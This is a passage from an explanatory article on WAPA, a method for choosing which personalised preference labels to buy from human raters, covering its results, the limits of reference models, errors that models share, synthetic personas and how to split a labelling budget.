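| 20% true, chosen by WAPA | 84.8 | 77.6% | 81.8 | 74.8% |
| All true | 85.0 | 77.8% | 86.1 | 79.7% |

WAPA improved Llama more than Qwen in absolute terms, but Llama had much more to gain from the remaining labels. A developer shouldn't assume that a fifth of the labels will work nearly as well as the full set.

The choice of welfare settings barely affected the trained model. In two collections, four combinations of γ and ρ produced utilities within 0.13 points of one another. With ρ = 1, doubling the target group's weight lowered that group's utility after training by 0.1 points in both collections, despite the extra labels. Perhaps a single network learns about each person from labels that describe similar people, so it matters less who supplied them. Most of WAPA's benefit after training therefore seems to come from finding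 mistakes rather than from deciding whose to correct.

Thirteen people also ranked free-form responses for 96 combinations of an invented person and a prompt. On average, they ranked the WAPA-trained model about level with the one trained on all true labels and ahead of those trained with random or entropy-based selection. This is weak evidence because the raters were judging what would suit an invented person, and where several ranked the same responses, they agreed on the order of only 48% of response pairs, about the rate expected by chance.

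### Using the references as labellers

A developer who already has the references' predictions could also use them as labels. In the Roleplay data, replacing every Qwen3-4B prediction with the references' average raised utility from 81.6 to 85.1 without any human labels. Collecting a random 20% of the true labels raised it to 85.3.

WAPA's advantage also shrinks when the references' predictions fill in the comparisons that nobody asked about. WAPA's choices then give an average utility of 89.7, compared with 89.3 for choosing by disagreement among the references. With the small model's predictions, WAPA had led by 3 points. If p and μ are equal, WAPA's score reduces to μ(1 − μ), which ranks items exactly as entropy does. A developer with good reference labels may therefore need little more than ordinary uncertainty routing, although in their ablations Ding and colleagues test uncertainty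 routing only with the small model's labels.

The references aren't free either. They processed about 510 million tokens for the Roleplay experiments, a cost that the 20% budget leaves out.

### Mistakes that the references share

WAPA can't detect an error that the AI and the references share. If they all give A a 90% chance but the person prefers B, the score is only 0.09, while the actual squared error is 0.81. Because the score is low, WAPA probably won't select that label for human rating.

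Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied this problem with 15 open-weight models that judged factual claims. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates e₁ and e₂, and their errors have correlation r, they both accept the same false claim at a rate of

e₁e₂ + r √(e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂)).

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, they accept the same false claim 4% of the time, so checking disagreements exposes 80% of each model's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they accept the same false claim 8.8% of the time, and checking disagreements exposes only 56%.

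Choosing models from different companies helped only a little, if at all. With one method of reading answers from the models' internal activity, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another method, the mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%. More accurate models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they tend to make more similar mistakes.

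WAPA didn't depend on any one reference in the Roleplay tests. It still beat the other methods when Ding and colleagues removed each reference in turn or used only one. But this robustness may be partly due to the dataset, because language models also produced the labels treated as true.

### Invented people and real answers

Singh and colleagues used public language models to generate more than a million preferences for invented users. When a profile was too vague to imply a clear preference, they had a model add detail until the preference was clear. We don't have such complete descriptions of real people, and the traits recorded in the PluriHarms study predicted little about how a person would rate harm.

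Singh and colleagues have some evidence that a model can learn about real preferences from invented ones. Their model, trained on invented preferences, reads a few of a user's earlier choices instead of a profile. Real users preferred its responses to an unpersonalised model's 70% of the time. This supports using such data for training, but it doesn't test whether reference models can identify where an AI misjudges a real person.

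The closest test of that used OpinionQA, a collection of real survey answers. Ding and colleagues took 3,130 Americans who had each answered 30 multiple-choice questions. With 20% of the answers, WAPA reached an average utility of 58 to 60, about 3.5 points above the best alternative in every region. The starting point was very low, however, at 42 to 44. If a question has K options, giving each one an equal chance scores

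50 × (1 + 1/K),

which is 60 to 67 for the three to five options in this survey. A developer could have beaten WAPA's result by ignoring the small model and buying no answers at all. Equal chances carry no information about anyone, so this would be useless for personalisation. It does show that the small model was badly overconfident, and correcting its confidence first might have removed many of the errors that WAPA spent labels on. Ding and colleagues did not train a model on the survey data.

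### When each person has their own right answer

Suppose Ana wants a tutor to ask guiding questions and Ben wants it to give a short answer. A pooled dataset records a 50–50 split. WAPA's data records each person's preference separately, so an AI that predicts both correctly makes no error even though they disagree. A pair of responses that divides the population evenly may therefore need no human labels, while a pair on which everyone agrees may need many if the AI gets it wrong.

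The remaining kind of disagreement is within one person, and WAPA has no place for it. It treats a single label as that person's true answer. Suppose Ana would choose response A 70% of the time, and the AI correctly predicts 70%. WAPA expects a human label to remove a squared error of

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

But the label replaces 70% with either 100% or 0%. If Ana answered again, the expected squared error would be

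0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42,

twice what it was before anyone asked. Ghafouri and colleagues' repeated ratings suggest that such changes of mind are common enough to matter. Asking some people the same question twice would show how much to trust one answer.

Much of the benefit disappears if the developer needs one policy for everybody. Suppose 10% of users want guiding questions, 90% want short answers, and the AI wrongly predicts that everyone wants short answers. Spending the WAPA budget on the 10% could correct all their labels, but the pooled vote would only change from 100–0 to 90–10, and a single reward model would still favour the short answer. WAPA makes a group's labels more accurate without giving the group more votes, since every person keeps the same number of comparisons. To give the minority more influence, the developer would have to weight its labels more heavily in training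 or let the model's behaviour depend on the user.

### True labels or judgments of AI outputs

Every human label in WAPA costs the same. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) consider how to split a budget between two kinds of human answer with different prices. Two AI models each guess a value for an item, such as how polite a message is. A person can either supply the true value or, more cheaply, say which guess is closer. Their method, preference-calibrated active learning (PCAL), uses a small labelled set to decide how often to buy each kind of answer. PCAL aims to estimate a statistic as precisely as possible and does not train a reward model.

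In the simplest version, every item has the same chance of getting a true label. If a true label costs c times as much as a comparison, the best plan includes some comparisons whenever

c > (information gained from a true label) / (information gained from a comparison).

Both gains count only information that the AI guesses don't already provide. If a true label adds 10 units of information and a comparison adds 2, comparisons belong in the plan once a true label costs more than five times as much as a comparison.

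Comparisons usually can't replace true labels completely. A person asked whether 10 or 12 is closer to the true value will choose 12 whether that value is 12 or 20. Dong and colleagues prove that when true labels contain information that comparisons lack, the variance of the estimate grows without limit as the share of true labels approaches zero.

The researchers tested PCAL on 5,512 online requests to estimate how politeness relates to hedges such as "maybe". When a true label cost 100 times as much as a comparison, PCAL gave narrower confidence intervals than spending the whole budget on true labels, and they were still about as reliable as intended. But the "true" politeness score was the average of five people's ratings, which hides any disagreement among them. The researchers also calculated the comparisons from those averages instead of asking raters to choose the better guess, so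 the test didn't include the mistakes raters might make when choosing.

This division of the budget suits questions with an answer that someone can look up or measure, such as whether a response is factually accurate. Skywork's annotators improved the reward model far more when they looked up claims than when they only read the two responses, so a developer could weigh the price of a careful check against that of a quick choice in much the same way. The method is less suited to matters of taste, because the person's choice is already what the developer wants to know and the developer can't pay for a more accurate label.
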